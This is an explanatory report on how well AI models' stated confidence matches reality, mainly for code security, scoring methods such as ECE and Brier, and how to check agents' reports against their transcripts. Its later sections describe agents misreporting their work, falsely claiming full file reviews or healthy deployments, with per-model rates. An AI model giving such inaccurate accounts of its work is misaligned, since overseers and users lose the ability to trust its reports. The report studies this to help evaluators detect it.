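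Training chat models on human ratings of their answers tends to spoil the calibration of their token probabilities, which made written confidence a more attractive alternative. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) found that asking ChatGPT, GPT-4 or Claude for a probability often cut the expected calibration error (ECE) by about half compared with probabilities estimated from repeated samples. Having the model offer several possible answers first helped further. With four guesses instead of one, ChatGPT's ECE on science questions fell from 0.234 to 0.065. Xiong and colleagues, however, found that stated confidences mostly lay between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five, and that the answers were right much less often than that.

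Work from 2025 and 2026 finds the same clustering in small models, while the best large ones do better. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) sampled answers from three small open models that reason in writing before they answer. Fewer than 5% of the responses had a confidence below 50%, and wrong answers got high numbers too. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) put 200 multiple-choice questions to 15 commercial models. Claude Opus 4.6 used the whole range of numbers, and its answers were right more often when the number was higher. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave nearly all its answers a confidence either near 25%, which is a pure guess among four options, or above 80%. Five of the 15 models had a larger average squared gap between the stated probability and the result than someone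 who guesses at random and says "25%" every time.

A model that states a poorly calibrated confidence may still have the information needed for a better estimate. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that researchers can extract a well-calibrated estimate of accuracy from a model's internal activity, and that this signal is almost unrelated to the one behind the stated confidence. Writing the number as text may also lose some of the information. In *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) found that models write only a handful of different values, and that right and wrong answers receive the same ones. Their alternative uses the relative probability of two reserved tokens. This probability can take any value, but the method requires training the model.

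### What number is "should be safe"?

When a model has already written "this rule should be safe", an evaluator can convert the words into a number in two ways, which measure different things.

One way to convert verbal confidence into a number is to find out what people understand by the words. *"Very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) combines several studies of human readers into a table where "very likely" stands for 85%, "quite likely" for 72%, "somewhat likely" for 59% and "not likely" for 21%. These are averages, and readers disagree. In one of the studies, the middle half of the answers for "likely" ranged from 55% to 85%. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) notes that only five expressions have meanings stable enough for a standard scale ("very likely", "likely", "possible", "unlikely" and "very unlikely"), and that people interpret negative wording less precisely. This is awkward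 for security, where it is natural to write "unlikely to be exploitable".

"Should be safe" is not on such lists, and it can mean either "I expect it is safe" or "it is supposed to be safe". Researchers often give sentences like this to a second model, which rates how assertive they sound. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses this method and checks the ratings against human judgments. Its prompt gives the maximum score to an answer that avoids the question, so an evaluator has to remove abstentions first. Otherwise "I can't tell from this file whether the port is open" could count as complete confidence that it is closed.

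The other way to assign a probability to a phrase is to measure how often it is true when a particular model uses it. Suppose an evaluator collects 200 cases in which a model wrote "should be safe", checks them with an oracle, and finds that 130 were true. For that model and that kind of work, the phrase corresponds to a 65% probability. Users who take it to mean 85% overestimate by 20 points. Tian and colleagues tried both approaches on ChatGPT. On questions that invite common misconceptions, taking the probabilities from a survey of 123 people gave an ECE of 0.306, while taking them from the model's own record on other questions gave 0.125.

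A bare assurance has no confidence word to convert into a number, but readers still infer a degree of certainty from it. In an experiment in *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), people rated the apparent confidence of unhedged messages at about 86 out of 100. When the researchers added hedges to only the messages that were wrong, the ratings of those messages fell to about 36, and the share that people accepted fell from 59% to 34%. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) likewise instructs its rating model to score unhedged sentences towards 100. An evaluator who excludes every assurance without a number would therefore exclude many of the most confident-sounding ones.

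### Estimates before, during and after a coding task

An evaluator can ask an agent for its confidence at several points in its work. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compared these points on 100 tasks drawn at random from SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming jobs in real projects. The reference solutions change an average of 107 lines across four files. Three models attempted every task, and the project's tests determined whether each attempt succeeded, so the results measure functional success, not security.

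A second agent running the same model estimated the first agent's chance of success. It could read files and search the project's history, but not run code or change anything. Before the work began, it saw only the task and the project. At 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps, it saw the attempt so far. Afterwards, it saw the finished patch. In another version, the prompt included an instruction to look for bugs in the patch before giving an estimate. The table gives the average estimates.

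| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Estimate before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| At 25% of the steps | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| At 50% of the steps | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| At 75% of the steps | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| After the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| After the work, looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |

The estimates fell during the work and rose again once there was a finished patch to look at. They fell by about the same amount in successful and failed attempts, so the drop wasn't a useful sign that an attempt was going wrong. Three quarters of the way through the steps, Claude's average estimate was even below its success rate, but its estimates still didn't show which attempts would fail.

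Seeing the finished patch didn't help much either. AUROC, a standard measure of discrimination, is the probability that a randomly chosen success gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Between estimates made before the work and those made afterwards, AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.58 for GPT, from 0.53 to 0.51 for Gemini and from 0.64 to 0.55 for Claude. With only 22 to 35 successes per model, these differences could be due to chance, although all three are in the same direction. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking patch reassures the reviewer. On one task, adding a dark-mode setting to a web browser, the agent first estimated a 45% chance of success because it might not find the exact name of an internal setting. It raised its estimate to 82% after seeing a tidy patch that turned out to fail.

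Agreement between the models did not make their predictions reliable. Before attempting the tasks, all three models predicted the same outcome, success or failure, on 87% of them, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also finds that agents' stated confidence exceeds their success rate. It describes the numbers as useful for ranking attempts but not as probabilities. But the AUROC figures from Kaddour and colleagues are too close to 0.5 for even ranking to be dependable on their tasks.

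### Does looking for bugs add information?

The bug-finding prompt reduced ECE from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. In one case, a patch meant to make a library website return an extra book identifier failed. The ordinary reviewer had given it a confidence of 85% because the one-line addition looked sensible. The bug-finding reviewer gave it 25% after finding that a later function would drop the identifier.

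When most attempts fail and most estimates are high, though, anything that lowers the estimates will improve calibration, even if the reviewer is no better at telling failed patches from working ones. Kaddour and colleagues therefore checked whether the prompt lowered estimates more for the failed patches.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average fall, working patches | 11 points | 5 points | 8 points |
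| Average fall, failed patches | 12 points | 18 points | 16 points |
| p-value of the difference | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| AUROC, ordinary review | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC, looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

The bug-finding prompt lowered all of GPT's estimates by about the same amount. Rescaling the ordinary estimates with a simple formula fitted to known results gave an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.01, far better than the prompt's 0.30. But rescaling can't add information about which patches to reject, and the prompt didn't either.

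For Gemini and Claude, the estimates fell further on failed patches, as they should if the reviewers were finding real bugs. Neither difference is statistically significant, so this is only weak evidence that they were. The bug-finding reviewers also averaged 23 steps and $0.52 per patch, compared with 13 steps and $0.23 for ordinary reviewers. Some of the improvement may come from the extra reading, and an ordinary reviewer told to take as many steps might have improved as much.

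Other experiments suggest that critical prompts lower confidence in general. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025), models became 10 to 11 points more confident over the course of a debate, but only 3 points more confident when prompted to consider how their opponent could win. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that models shown opposing advice can become less confident than the evidence justifies. A model told to find attacks might likewise underrate a sound firewall rule. Evaluators who use such a prompt should include configurations known to be sound and check that these still score high.

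The low success rates also contribute to the overconfidence in these results. If a newer model solved 73% of the tasks and still predicted 73% on average, its average overconfidence would disappear, even if it were no better at identifying which patches had failed.

### What to fix before asking

Kaddour and colleagues asked Gemini for its confidence in three ways, before or after the work, and got an expected calibration error (ECE) anywhere from 0.53 to 0.77. An evaluator who tries several ways and reports the best result could make a model look better calibrated than it is, so evaluators need to choose how and when to ask in advance.

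The evaluator can get the estimate from the model in the conversation where it did the work, from the same model in a new session, or from a different model. A different model is not always a stricter reviewer. On 25 tasks, GPT gave Gemini's patches an average of 51%, lower than Gemini's own 72%, but Gemini gave GPT's patches an average of 91%, higher than GPT's own 74%.

The meaning of a stated confidence depends on when the model gives it. An estimate made before the work predicts whether the model will succeed at the task, while one made afterwards judges a particular result. Only the later estimate can serve as the confidence behind an assurance that the work is now secure.

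A stated confidence also depends on the evidence available. A reviewer who sees the firewall rule without the list of addresses can't know that the range includes the Wi-Fi, and one who can try a connection from a laptop on the Wi-Fi hardly needs to estimate. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) finds that stated confidence changes with the wording of the request, though less in larger models, so the exact prompt should be recorded with the evidence. The treatment of refusals should be recorded too. ffrench-Constant and colleagues counted a refusal as a random guess at 25% confidence, because leaving refusals out would make models that decline the hard questions look better than they are.

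Finally, the evaluator chooses the claim that the model will assess. The question "How confident are you that the firewall is secure?" is too vague to score the answer. For the example rule, the evaluator could have the same model, in a new session, read the rule and the list of addresses before anyone applies the rule. The model would then give the probability that no computer outside 10.0.4.0 to 10.0.4.255 will be able to open a connection to the database on port 5432. A single successful connection from the office Wi-Fi, which is outside that range, would show that the claim is false.

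## Scoring stated confidence in security

An evaluator can use several standard scores to compare a model's stated confidence in each claim with an oracle's verdict on whether the claim was true. A model can do well on one score and badly on another.

Suppose a model declares 100 functions secure and states a confidence for each, and experts then check them all.

| Stated confidence | Claims | True | Share true |
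|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 27 | 45% |
| 70% | 30 | 15 | 50% |
| 50% | 10 | 5 | 50% |

The model's average confidence is 80%, but only 47 of its claims are true.

### Five scores for 100 claims

In the formulas below, $n$ is the number of claims and $p_i$ is the stated confidence in claim $i$, written as a fraction. The outcome $y_i$ is 1 if claim $i$ is true and 0 if it is false.

The overconfidence gap is the average confidence minus the share of claims that are true:

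$$\text{Gap} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)$$

The gap here is 0.80 − 0.47 = 0.33. A negative gap would mean the model was underconfident. Errors in opposite directions cancel out, so a model can have a gap of zero even if it is badly overconfident in half its claims and badly underconfident in the other half.

Expected calibration error (ECE) limits this cancelling by sorting the claims into groups with similar confidence, called bins, and measuring the gap in each bin without its sign. If bin $b$ holds $n_b$ claims, then

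$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b}\frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\text{share true in } b - \text{average confidence in } b\bigr|$$

With one bin for each stated value, the ECE in the example is 0.6 × 0.45 + 0.3 × 0.20 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.33. This equals the gap because the model isn't underconfident in any bin.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the result:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

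A true claim at 90% adds 0.01 to the sum, and a false one adds 0.81. The 60 claims at 90% add 27.0, the 30 at 70% add 8.7, and the 10 at 50% add 2.5. Dividing the total of 38.2 by the 100 claims gives a Brier score of 0.382. Lower is better, and answering "50%" every time would score 0.25. A model gets its best expected Brier score by reporting what it believes, which is why ffrench-Constant and colleagues made the Brier score their main measure.

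False Trust counts the claims that a user is most likely to accept wrongly. For a threshold $\tau$, usually 0.8, it is

$$\text{FT}(\tau) = \frac{\text{number of false claims with } p_i \ge \tau}{n}$$

In the example, 33 of the 60 claims made with 90% confidence are false. False Trust is 33% because the denominator is all 100 claims. A user who accepts only the confident claims will find that 55% of them are false.

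To calculate AUROC, the evaluator compares every true claim with every false one and counts how often the true claim has the higher confidence, with a tie counting as half:

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{\text{pairs ranked correctly} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{ties}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Pairing each of the 47 true claims with each of the 53 false ones gives 2,491 pairs. The model states higher confidence in the true claim in 615 pairs and equal confidence in 1,141, which gives an AUROC of 0.476. That is slightly worse than chance, so this model's confidence does not help identify the false claims.

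### Why one score is not enough

The next table compares the model with two other sets of confidence values for the same 100 claims.

| Confidence values | ECE | Brier | False Trust | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 0.33 | 0.382 | 33% | 0.48 |
| 47% for every claim | 0 | 0.249 | 0% | 0.50 |
| 95% for each true claim, 85% for each false one | 0.47 | 0.384 | 53% | 1.00 |

Saying "47%" every time gives a perfect ECE and no False Trust, but no discrimination. The values in the bottom row discriminate perfectly but have the worst ECE and the most False Trust. Their Brier score is almost the same as the model's, because the Brier score combines calibration and discrimination in one number.

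An evaluator can correct the bottom row by recalibration, which replaces each stated value with the success rate observed for it. Past results would show that 95% means "true" and 85% means "false". Recalibrating the model's own values would turn 90% into 45% and both 70% and 50% into 50%. That would lower ECE to zero and the Brier score to 0.2485, barely better than the 0.2491 for saying "47%" every time.

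Recalibration that keeps claims in the same order can't change AUROC. Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, show the effect on models trained to sort C functions into vulnerable and clean. For one of these models, CodeBERT, recalibration cut the ECE of a score based on its output probabilities from about 0.13 to 0.02. But it left a measure of how accurate the remaining verdicts were, as more and more of the least certain ones were discarded, near 0.754.

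Conversely, *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports that some models' confidence on general tasks separated right answers from wrong ones well despite a high ECE.

ECE also depends on how claims are binned. Suppose a model states 90% confidence in 50 claims and 10% in another 50, and half of each group are true. The ECE is 0.4 with two bins and zero with one. Small samples can also inflate ECE. If a perfectly calibrated model spread 100 claims evenly over ten bins, chance alone would produce an ECE of about 0.1.

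Pooling different situations can also hide errors. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) followed agents through general tasks of up to 50 steps. They found that the agents were overconfident late in the runs, but this didn't show up in the average over all steps. An ECE averaged over easy and hard security claims could also hide overconfidence about the hard ones.

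### The main study of confidence in security

Siddiq and colleagues published the first large study of these scores for code security in June 2026. They gave three models, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-2.0-Flash and Qwen3-Coder-Next, 100 Python tasks that each invite a particular kind of vulnerability. Each model wrote 20 programs per task at each of six temperature settings, which control how random the output is, for a total of 36,000 programs. The researchers ran functional tests and exploit tests on every program.

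The table gives averages over the six temperatures. The average confidence and the Brier score for a constant answer are calculated from the published figures.

| | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini-2.0-Flash | Qwen3-Coder-Next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs that worked and resisted the exploits | 14% | 17% | 6% |
| Average stated confidence in security | 60% | 40% | 47% |
| ECE | 0.463 | 0.254 | 0.414 |
| Brier score | 0.377 | 0.258 | 0.368 |
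| Brier score for always stating the success rate | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| False Trust | 33.9% | 17.5% | 38.3% |

The ECEs were high even though two of the three models had an average confidence below 50%, because very few of their programs passed. All three models would have had better Brier scores if they had always answered "50%". Changing the temperature hardly affected these results.

Siddiq and colleagues also tried other ways of obtaining a confidence score. Token probabilities did worst, with an ECE of about 0.80 for both models that provided them, and nearly every insecure program got a confidence of at least 80%. The results agree with work on whether code functions correctly. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Rathnasuriya and Yang, 2026) compared 17 measures on small open models. The measures were taken during or after code generation, and most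 were based on token probabilities or agreement between samples. The best AUROC for any model and set of tasks was just under 0.70.

Asking the model to list possible vulnerabilities before giving a number seemed to produce much better calibration, but there was no sign that it helped the model tell secure programs from insecure ones. At the highest temperature, GPT-4o-mini's ECE with this method was about 0.07, compared with 0.55 at the lowest. Its average confidence had dropped from about 70% to 15%, close to the 12% of programs that were secure. Its Brier score was 0.12, slightly worse than the 0.11 it would have scored by saying "12%" for every program.

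The pass rate for each task had the best score in the study, an ECE of almost exactly zero, but it comes from the oracle's results and so doesn't measure the model's own judgment. If GPT-4o-mini's successes had been spread evenly over the tasks, the pass rate's Brier score would have been about 0.12. It was between 0.01 and 0.03, so programs for the same task mostly passed or failed together, and twenty of them provide much less information than twenty independent observations.

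The published margins of error don't seem to allow for this. The 95% interval for GPT-4o-mini's False Trust runs from 31.8% to 35.9%, about as wide as it would be for 2,000 independent programs. If each task counted as a single observation, the interval would run from roughly 25% to 43%. *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (2026), a study of models that mark students' work, avoids the problem by keeping all of a student's answers together when it calculates its intervals. An evaluator of code could likewise keep all of a task's programs together.

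### A question and a label that do not match

Siddiq and colleagues prompted each model to assume that its code worked, but their oracle counts broken code as insecure. If a model gave a 90% chance that a program with a missing import was secure, assuming it worked, the model may have been right but would still lose points.

The mismatch affects much of the data, since 64% of GPT-4o-mini's programs, 46% of Gemini's and 86% of Qwen's did not work. A fairer comparison uses only the working programs, because the question's assumption is true for them.

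| | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini-2.0-Flash | Qwen3-Coder-Next |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE, all programs | 0.464 | 0.252 | 0.413 |
| ECE, working programs only | 0.294 | 0.153 | 0.286 |
| Reduction | 37% | 39% | 31% |
| Programs discarded | 64% | 46% | 86% |

Siddiq and colleagues call this execution gating and present it as the most effective remedy they tried. But it lowers the figures by removing programs for which the question and the label don't match, not by changing any model's confidence, so the lower figures are better read as a corrected measurement. Running the functional tests first is still sensible, since a program that doesn't work isn't worth deploying.

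The correction also weakens the evidence for overconfidence. Among working programs, about 39% of GPT-4o-mini's, 31% of Gemini's and 44% of Qwen's were secure. If each model was as confident in its working programs, on average, as in all its programs, the overconfidence gap would be about 21 points for GPT-4o-mini, 9 for Gemini and only 3 for Qwen. Qwen's remaining ECE of 0.286 would then come mostly from a mix of overconfidence and underconfidence. Siddiq and colleagues give only the ECE for working programs, not the gap, so these estimates can't be checked.

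They also conclude that models judge the security of their code better than they judge whether it works. For every model, ECE was higher for functional correctness (0.42 to 0.78) than for security. They explain this by saying that a missing import or an unexpected feature of the test environment is invisible to the model, while a dangerous function call is in the code. Their conclusion may be right, but ECE alone doesn't establish it. The models' average confidence was above 90% for functional correctness and much lower for security, and lower confidence is enough to reduce ECE when most programs fail. AUROC would show whether the models discriminated better on security, but Siddiq and colleagues did not calculate it.

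### What the 33% refers to

Siddiq and colleagues tell practitioners that when GPT-4o-mini's confidence is at least 80%, its programs are insecure about 33% of the time. That figure is the model's False Trust, which their formula defines as a share of all programs, not just those with confidence of at least 80%.

The correct share must be much higher. For GPT-4o-mini, confident but insecure programs made up 33.9% of the total, and secure programs made up 14%. Even if the model had been confident about every secure program, at least 33.9 / (33.9 + 14), or 71%, of its confident claims would have been false. The same calculation gives at least 51% for Gemini and 86% for Qwen. Many of these programs may have counted as insecure only because they didn't work, but under the study's definition, someone who read the 33% as the chance that a confident claim was false would still have badly underestimated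 it.

The figures also appear inconsistent. Siddiq and colleagues give lower values for what appears to be the same measurement on the same 100 tasks when they compare security with functional correctness, and again when they compare single programs with larger projects.

| | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini-2.0-Flash | Qwen3-Coder-Next |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE in the main results | 0.463 | 0.254 | 0.414 |
| ECE in the later comparisons | 0.411 | 0.161 | 0.241 |
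| False Trust in the main results | 33.9% | 17.5% | 38.3% |
| False Trust in the later comparisons | 16.9% | 9.6% | 9.0% |

The study doesn't explain the difference. Qwen goes from having the most False Trust of the three models to having the least, so the results don't support ranking the models on this measure. With the lower values, at least 55% of GPT-4o-mini's confident claims would still be false.

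### Larger projects and failed builds

Siddiq and colleagues then gave the models 125 tasks in real projects written in C, Java, PHP or Python. Each model received a description of a known vulnerability and extracts from the project, and had to write a patch. A patch counted as secure if the project built, its tests passed and the exploit failed.

| | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini-2.0-Flash | Qwen3-Coder-Next |
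|---|---|---|---|
| ECE on single programs | 0.411 | 0.161 | 0.241 |
| ECE in projects | 0.697 | 0.721 | 0.734 |
| Secure patches | 16% | 11% | 7% |
| False Trust in projects | 83% | 70% | 74% |

The models' average confidence in their patches was roughly 80% to 85%. GPT-4o-mini gave nearly every insecure patch a confidence of at least 80%, since its False Trust and its share of secure patches add up to almost 100%. Reviewing only its patches with confidence below 80% would have caught almost none of the insecure ones.

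Siddiq and colleagues attribute the higher ECE partly to the difficulty of code that spans many files. But the models were also repairing a known vulnerability instead of writing a new program, and working in three additional languages, so the comparison can't show how much of the increase comes from project size.

Part of the increase comes from patches that didn't build. A patch that stops the project from compiling counts as insecure, even if it would have fixed the vulnerability. To estimate this part, Siddiq and colleagues recalculated ECE using only the patches that built and got 0.499 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.524 for Gemini and 0.517 for Qwen. They conclude that failed builds account for 82%, 58% and 45% of the increase respectively.

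These shares depend on the starting values, and this calculation goes back to the higher ones. With the lower ones, failed builds would account for about 65%, 50% and 23%. The ECE for all the project patches has also changed, to 0.661, 0.891 and 0.601. Failed builds clearly matter, but the data don't reliably show how much.

Stated confidence was badly wrong even after the researchers removed the patches that could not be installed. Among patches that built, ECE was about 0.5 for all three models, higher than for single programs. This result holds with any of the published values.

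### Using confidence to choose what to repair

A confidence score could still be useful if it helped identify which programs need fixing. Siddiq and colleagues tested this on the single-program tasks. They recalibrated the models' confidence on half the tasks, adding counts of risky patterns in the code, and used the other half for testing. They returned any program with a recalibrated confidence below 50% to the model that wrote it and asked the model to fix the vulnerabilities while keeping the program working, allowing up to three attempts.

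| | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini-2.0-Flash | Qwen3-Coder-Next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged programs that became secure | 1.0% | 0% | 2.4% |
| Working programs that broke | 69% | 7% | 70% |
| Secure programs, before and after | 6.9% → 3.7% | 15.5% → 15.5% | 5.8% → 2.4% |
| ECE, before and after | 0.469 → 0.569 | 0.195 → 0.487 | 0.216 → 0.740 |

The repairs made two models' programs less secure overall, because those models broke more good programs than they fixed bad ones. No model fixed any of the vulnerabilities that require replacing a dangerous component, such as pickle, a Python tool for saving data that can run an attacker's code when it loads a file. The models usually kept the dangerous call and added a superficial check around it.

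Siddiq and colleagues give good evidence that the models couldn't repair the risky programs, but not for their other conclusion, that the confidence scores picked out those programs correctly. Between 85% and 94% of the test programs were insecure, so a random selection would also have consisted mostly of insecure programs. To show that the confidence scores helped, they would have needed to compare selection by score with random selection.

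For the vulnerabilities that need a component replaced, a revised repair prompt that explicitly permitted the replacement let GPT-4o-mini remove 35% and Gemini 42%. But only 4.6% of GPT-4o-mini's repaired programs were both secure and working, and none of Gemini's were. Qwen removed almost none of its vulnerabilities.

When the prompt included two examples of insecure code with secure replacements, the models removed 61% to 65% of the vulnerabilities, but no more than 3.3% of any model's programs also passed the functional tests. When the prompt also asked for step-by-step reasoning, none of the three models produced a program that did both. An exploit may fail simply because the program doesn't run, so the 61% to 65% probably overstates the gain in security. But the functional tests were sometimes very strict, and many of GPT-4o-mini's failures came from a missing line break after "Greetings!".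 Neither figure is a good estimate of how many usable repairs the examples produced, and the study gives no reliable evidence that examples or reasoning prompts helped.

### Newer models

The models in this study are old or small by the standards of late 2026. GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024 and was a cheap model even then. The low success rates are a particular reason not to apply the ECEs to current models.

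Al Mamun and Uddin (2026), in *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation*, tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 119 other security tasks in five programming languages. They gave it descriptions of relevant weaknesses and had it test and repair its own code. With this method, 92.1% of its programs both worked and were secure, compared with over 87% for the best of the four other methods they tested. They did not ask the model to state its confidence.

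Suppose a model says "90%" about every program. If it succeeded 14% of the time, as GPT-4o-mini did, its ECE would be 0.76 and its False Trust 86%. If it succeeded 92.1% of the time, its ECE would be 0.02 and its False Trust about 8%. Its AUROC would be 0.5 in both cases, so the better calibration would come entirely from better programming.

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that, on general tasks, models are most overconfident when the tasks are hard and underconfident when they are easiest. Siddiq and colleagues chose tasks that invite vulnerabilities, which would tend to increase the overconfidence they measured. Ordinary programming work may include fewer tasks that do this.

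Some newer models are well calibrated on general multiple-choice questions. In ffrench-Constant and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both had a Brier score of 0.103, about the same as the 0.105 of a human volunteer who had internet access and one minute per question. Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly underconfident on all four types of question. A recent release date doesn't guarantee good calibration, since Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small model released at about the same time, scored 0.367. Kaddour and colleagues found that three models from around the start of 2026 greatly overestimated their success on programming tasks.

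No published study appears to have measured numerical confidence in security for the strongest models of late 2026. The closest is probably *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (Galea Curmi and Wilde, 2026), in which models searched a real program for vulnerabilities that were not yet public. In a separate session, each model then labelled its own findings as true, false, already fixed or uncertain. These labels contain no probabilities, so nobody can calculate an ECE or a Brier score from them. They also cover only the problems a model reported, whereas an assurance concerns the code in which it reported none.

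A new measurement would need to define "secure" in the question exactly as the oracle defines it. It should report the success rate, the AUROC, and the share of confident claims that were false alongside the ECE. Even good results would apply only to similar work. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026) warns that a low calibration error does not show that a model is safe for high-stakes use.

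## Checking an agent's report against what it did

Most assurances don't include a probability, so nobody can score them for calibration. An evaluator can still compare them with the transcript, which records the agent's messages, tool calls and tool results. If an agent writes that it read every file and ran the login tests, the transcript should contain the text of those files and the output of those tests.

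Comparing an agent's report with its transcript tests whether the report is accurate, not whether the system is secure. An overclaim is a report of work or completion that the agent's own transcript contradicts. An agent that skips half the files and says it read them all has overclaimed, even if the skipped half has no flaws.

### Checking a security audit claim by claim

The first step is to split the agent's report into separate claims. "I read the whole module, the tests pass and the login is secure" contains three. The second step is to find the tool results relevant to each claim. The agent's comments on its own progress don't count as evidence, because they can be as wrong as the final report.

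The third step is to compare the evidence with the claim. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, require the two to match in object, conditions and state, which includes the software version at the time. Their collection of real programming sessions has examples of each mismatch. One agent edited a list on a settings page, then reported that the change would appear on a separate card, the one the user had asked about. Another tested a plugin with a stand-in for the real client and assured the user that it would start normally, but it hung on the user's next try. A third pushed a fix and reported that production was "deployed and healthy", but the health check had passed for an older version and the new one hadn't started.

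The last step is to label the claim. It is supported if the evidence covers all of it, contradicted if the evidence shows it is false, and beyond the evidence if it goes further than anything the agent read or ran. Some claims need no test. If an agent says it changed a timeout setting, the edit is enough evidence. Yang and colleagues leave the claim unresolved when the relevant part of the record is missing.

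In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Fable 5 for a one-page brief on the security of a billing service in which they had planted four defects. The service stored full card numbers and returned them to callers, its statement download links never expired, a log kept password-reset links, and partners' bank details were unencrypted. The agent reported none of these defects, but it wrote "I read the full service source", which it described as roughly 2,300 lines in about 100 files.

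The first two rows of the table come from that audit. The other three are invented examples in which the agent could also run and change the code.

| Claim | Evidence | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The source has about 2,300 lines in about 100 files | The folder holds 2,253 lines in 100 files | Supported |
| "I read the full service source" | The agent opened 41 files and never opened the other 59 | Contradicted |
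| The service never returns a full card number | The agent read the refund code but not the file that defines payments | Beyond the evidence: wrong object |
| Customers can't open each other's invoices | The service refused one request from someone who wasn't logged in | Beyond the evidence: wrong conditions |
| The login tests pass | The tests passed, and then the agent changed the login code | Beyond the evidence: wrong time |

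The correct size in the first row doesn't support the second claim, because an agent can count lines without reading them. The third claim is false, because the card numbers were one of the planted defects. A checker with only the transcript wouldn't know the claim was false, but would know that the agent had no grounds for it and that somebody should open the payments file.

Checking the claims in a report doesn't reveal what the agent left out. In another run of the same audit, GPT-5.6 Terra opened 75 of the 100 files. Its message listed the areas it had covered, such as every web address the service responds to. It didn't mention the 25 unopened files, but it never claimed to have reviewed every file either. A checker therefore also has to start from the user's request, mark which parts the agent carried out, and see whether the report mentions the rest.

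### How often agents claim a full review

The audit is one of five review tasks in OverclaimBench, which Smyth and colleagues used to test twelve models. The other four were a security review of a Terraform configuration, a decision on whether to release a payments service, a check of 240 mathematical proofs, and a plan based on a software team's backlog. The results below pool all five tasks, so they concern file reviews in general, not only security. In the prompt, the researchers asked each agent to say how it had scoped its review.

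The agents left at least one file unopened in 774 of 1,140 runs, or 67.9%. Of the reports on these incomplete reviews, 409 falsely claimed a full review, 213 didn't mention the gap and 152 disclosed it. Smyth and colleagues count the first two groups, 80.4% of these reports, as misleading. Each model had 100 runs, except Gemini, which had 40.

| Model | Opened every file | Falsely claimed a full review | Didn't mention the gap | Admitted the gap |
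|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25 | 48 | 14 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39 | 36 | 0 | 25 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47 | 39 | 1 | 13 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 22 | 44 | 31 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 18 | 28 | 46 | 8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41 | 34 | 22 | 3 |
| Grok 4.6 | 18 | 8 | 54 | 20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (40 runs) | 0 | 22 | 12 | 6 |
| GLM-5.3 | 40 | 31 | 8 | 21 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 40 | 35 | 5 | 20 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33 | 42 | 15 | 10 |
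| Qwen3.8-27B | 43 | 42 | 5 | 10 |

The models misled in different ways. When Claude Opus 5 left files unopened, it either admitted this or claimed a full review, whereas Grok 4.6 mostly didn't mention it. The most useful figure for a user is probably the share of explicit full-review claims that were false, which was at least 53%. There were 409 false claims and at most 366 true ones, because only 366 runs opened every file.

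A file counted as opened if the agent's tool results contained at least one line that appears in no other file. A single search result from inside the file was enough, though seeing its name in a listing wasn't. Because this test is lenient, the 67.9% is a low estimate of how many reviews were incomplete. Agents saw every line unique to one file in only 19.3% of runs, and 17.8% of the runs that opened every file covered less than half of the lines. For instance, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote that it had read all 240 proofs when it had seen 57% of their lines, and its review still counted as complete.

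A program worked out which files the agent had opened, but a model, Claude Opus 4.8, decided what each report claimed. The model saw the report and the lists of opened and unopened files, but not the transcript. Smyth and colleagues had it judge each of the 774 reports eight times. All eight verdicts agreed for 91.1% of the reports, though the model could have made the same mistake every time. Most disagreements were about whether a report had falsely claimed a full review or only failed to mention that the review was incomplete, a distinction that doesn't affect the 80.4% figure.

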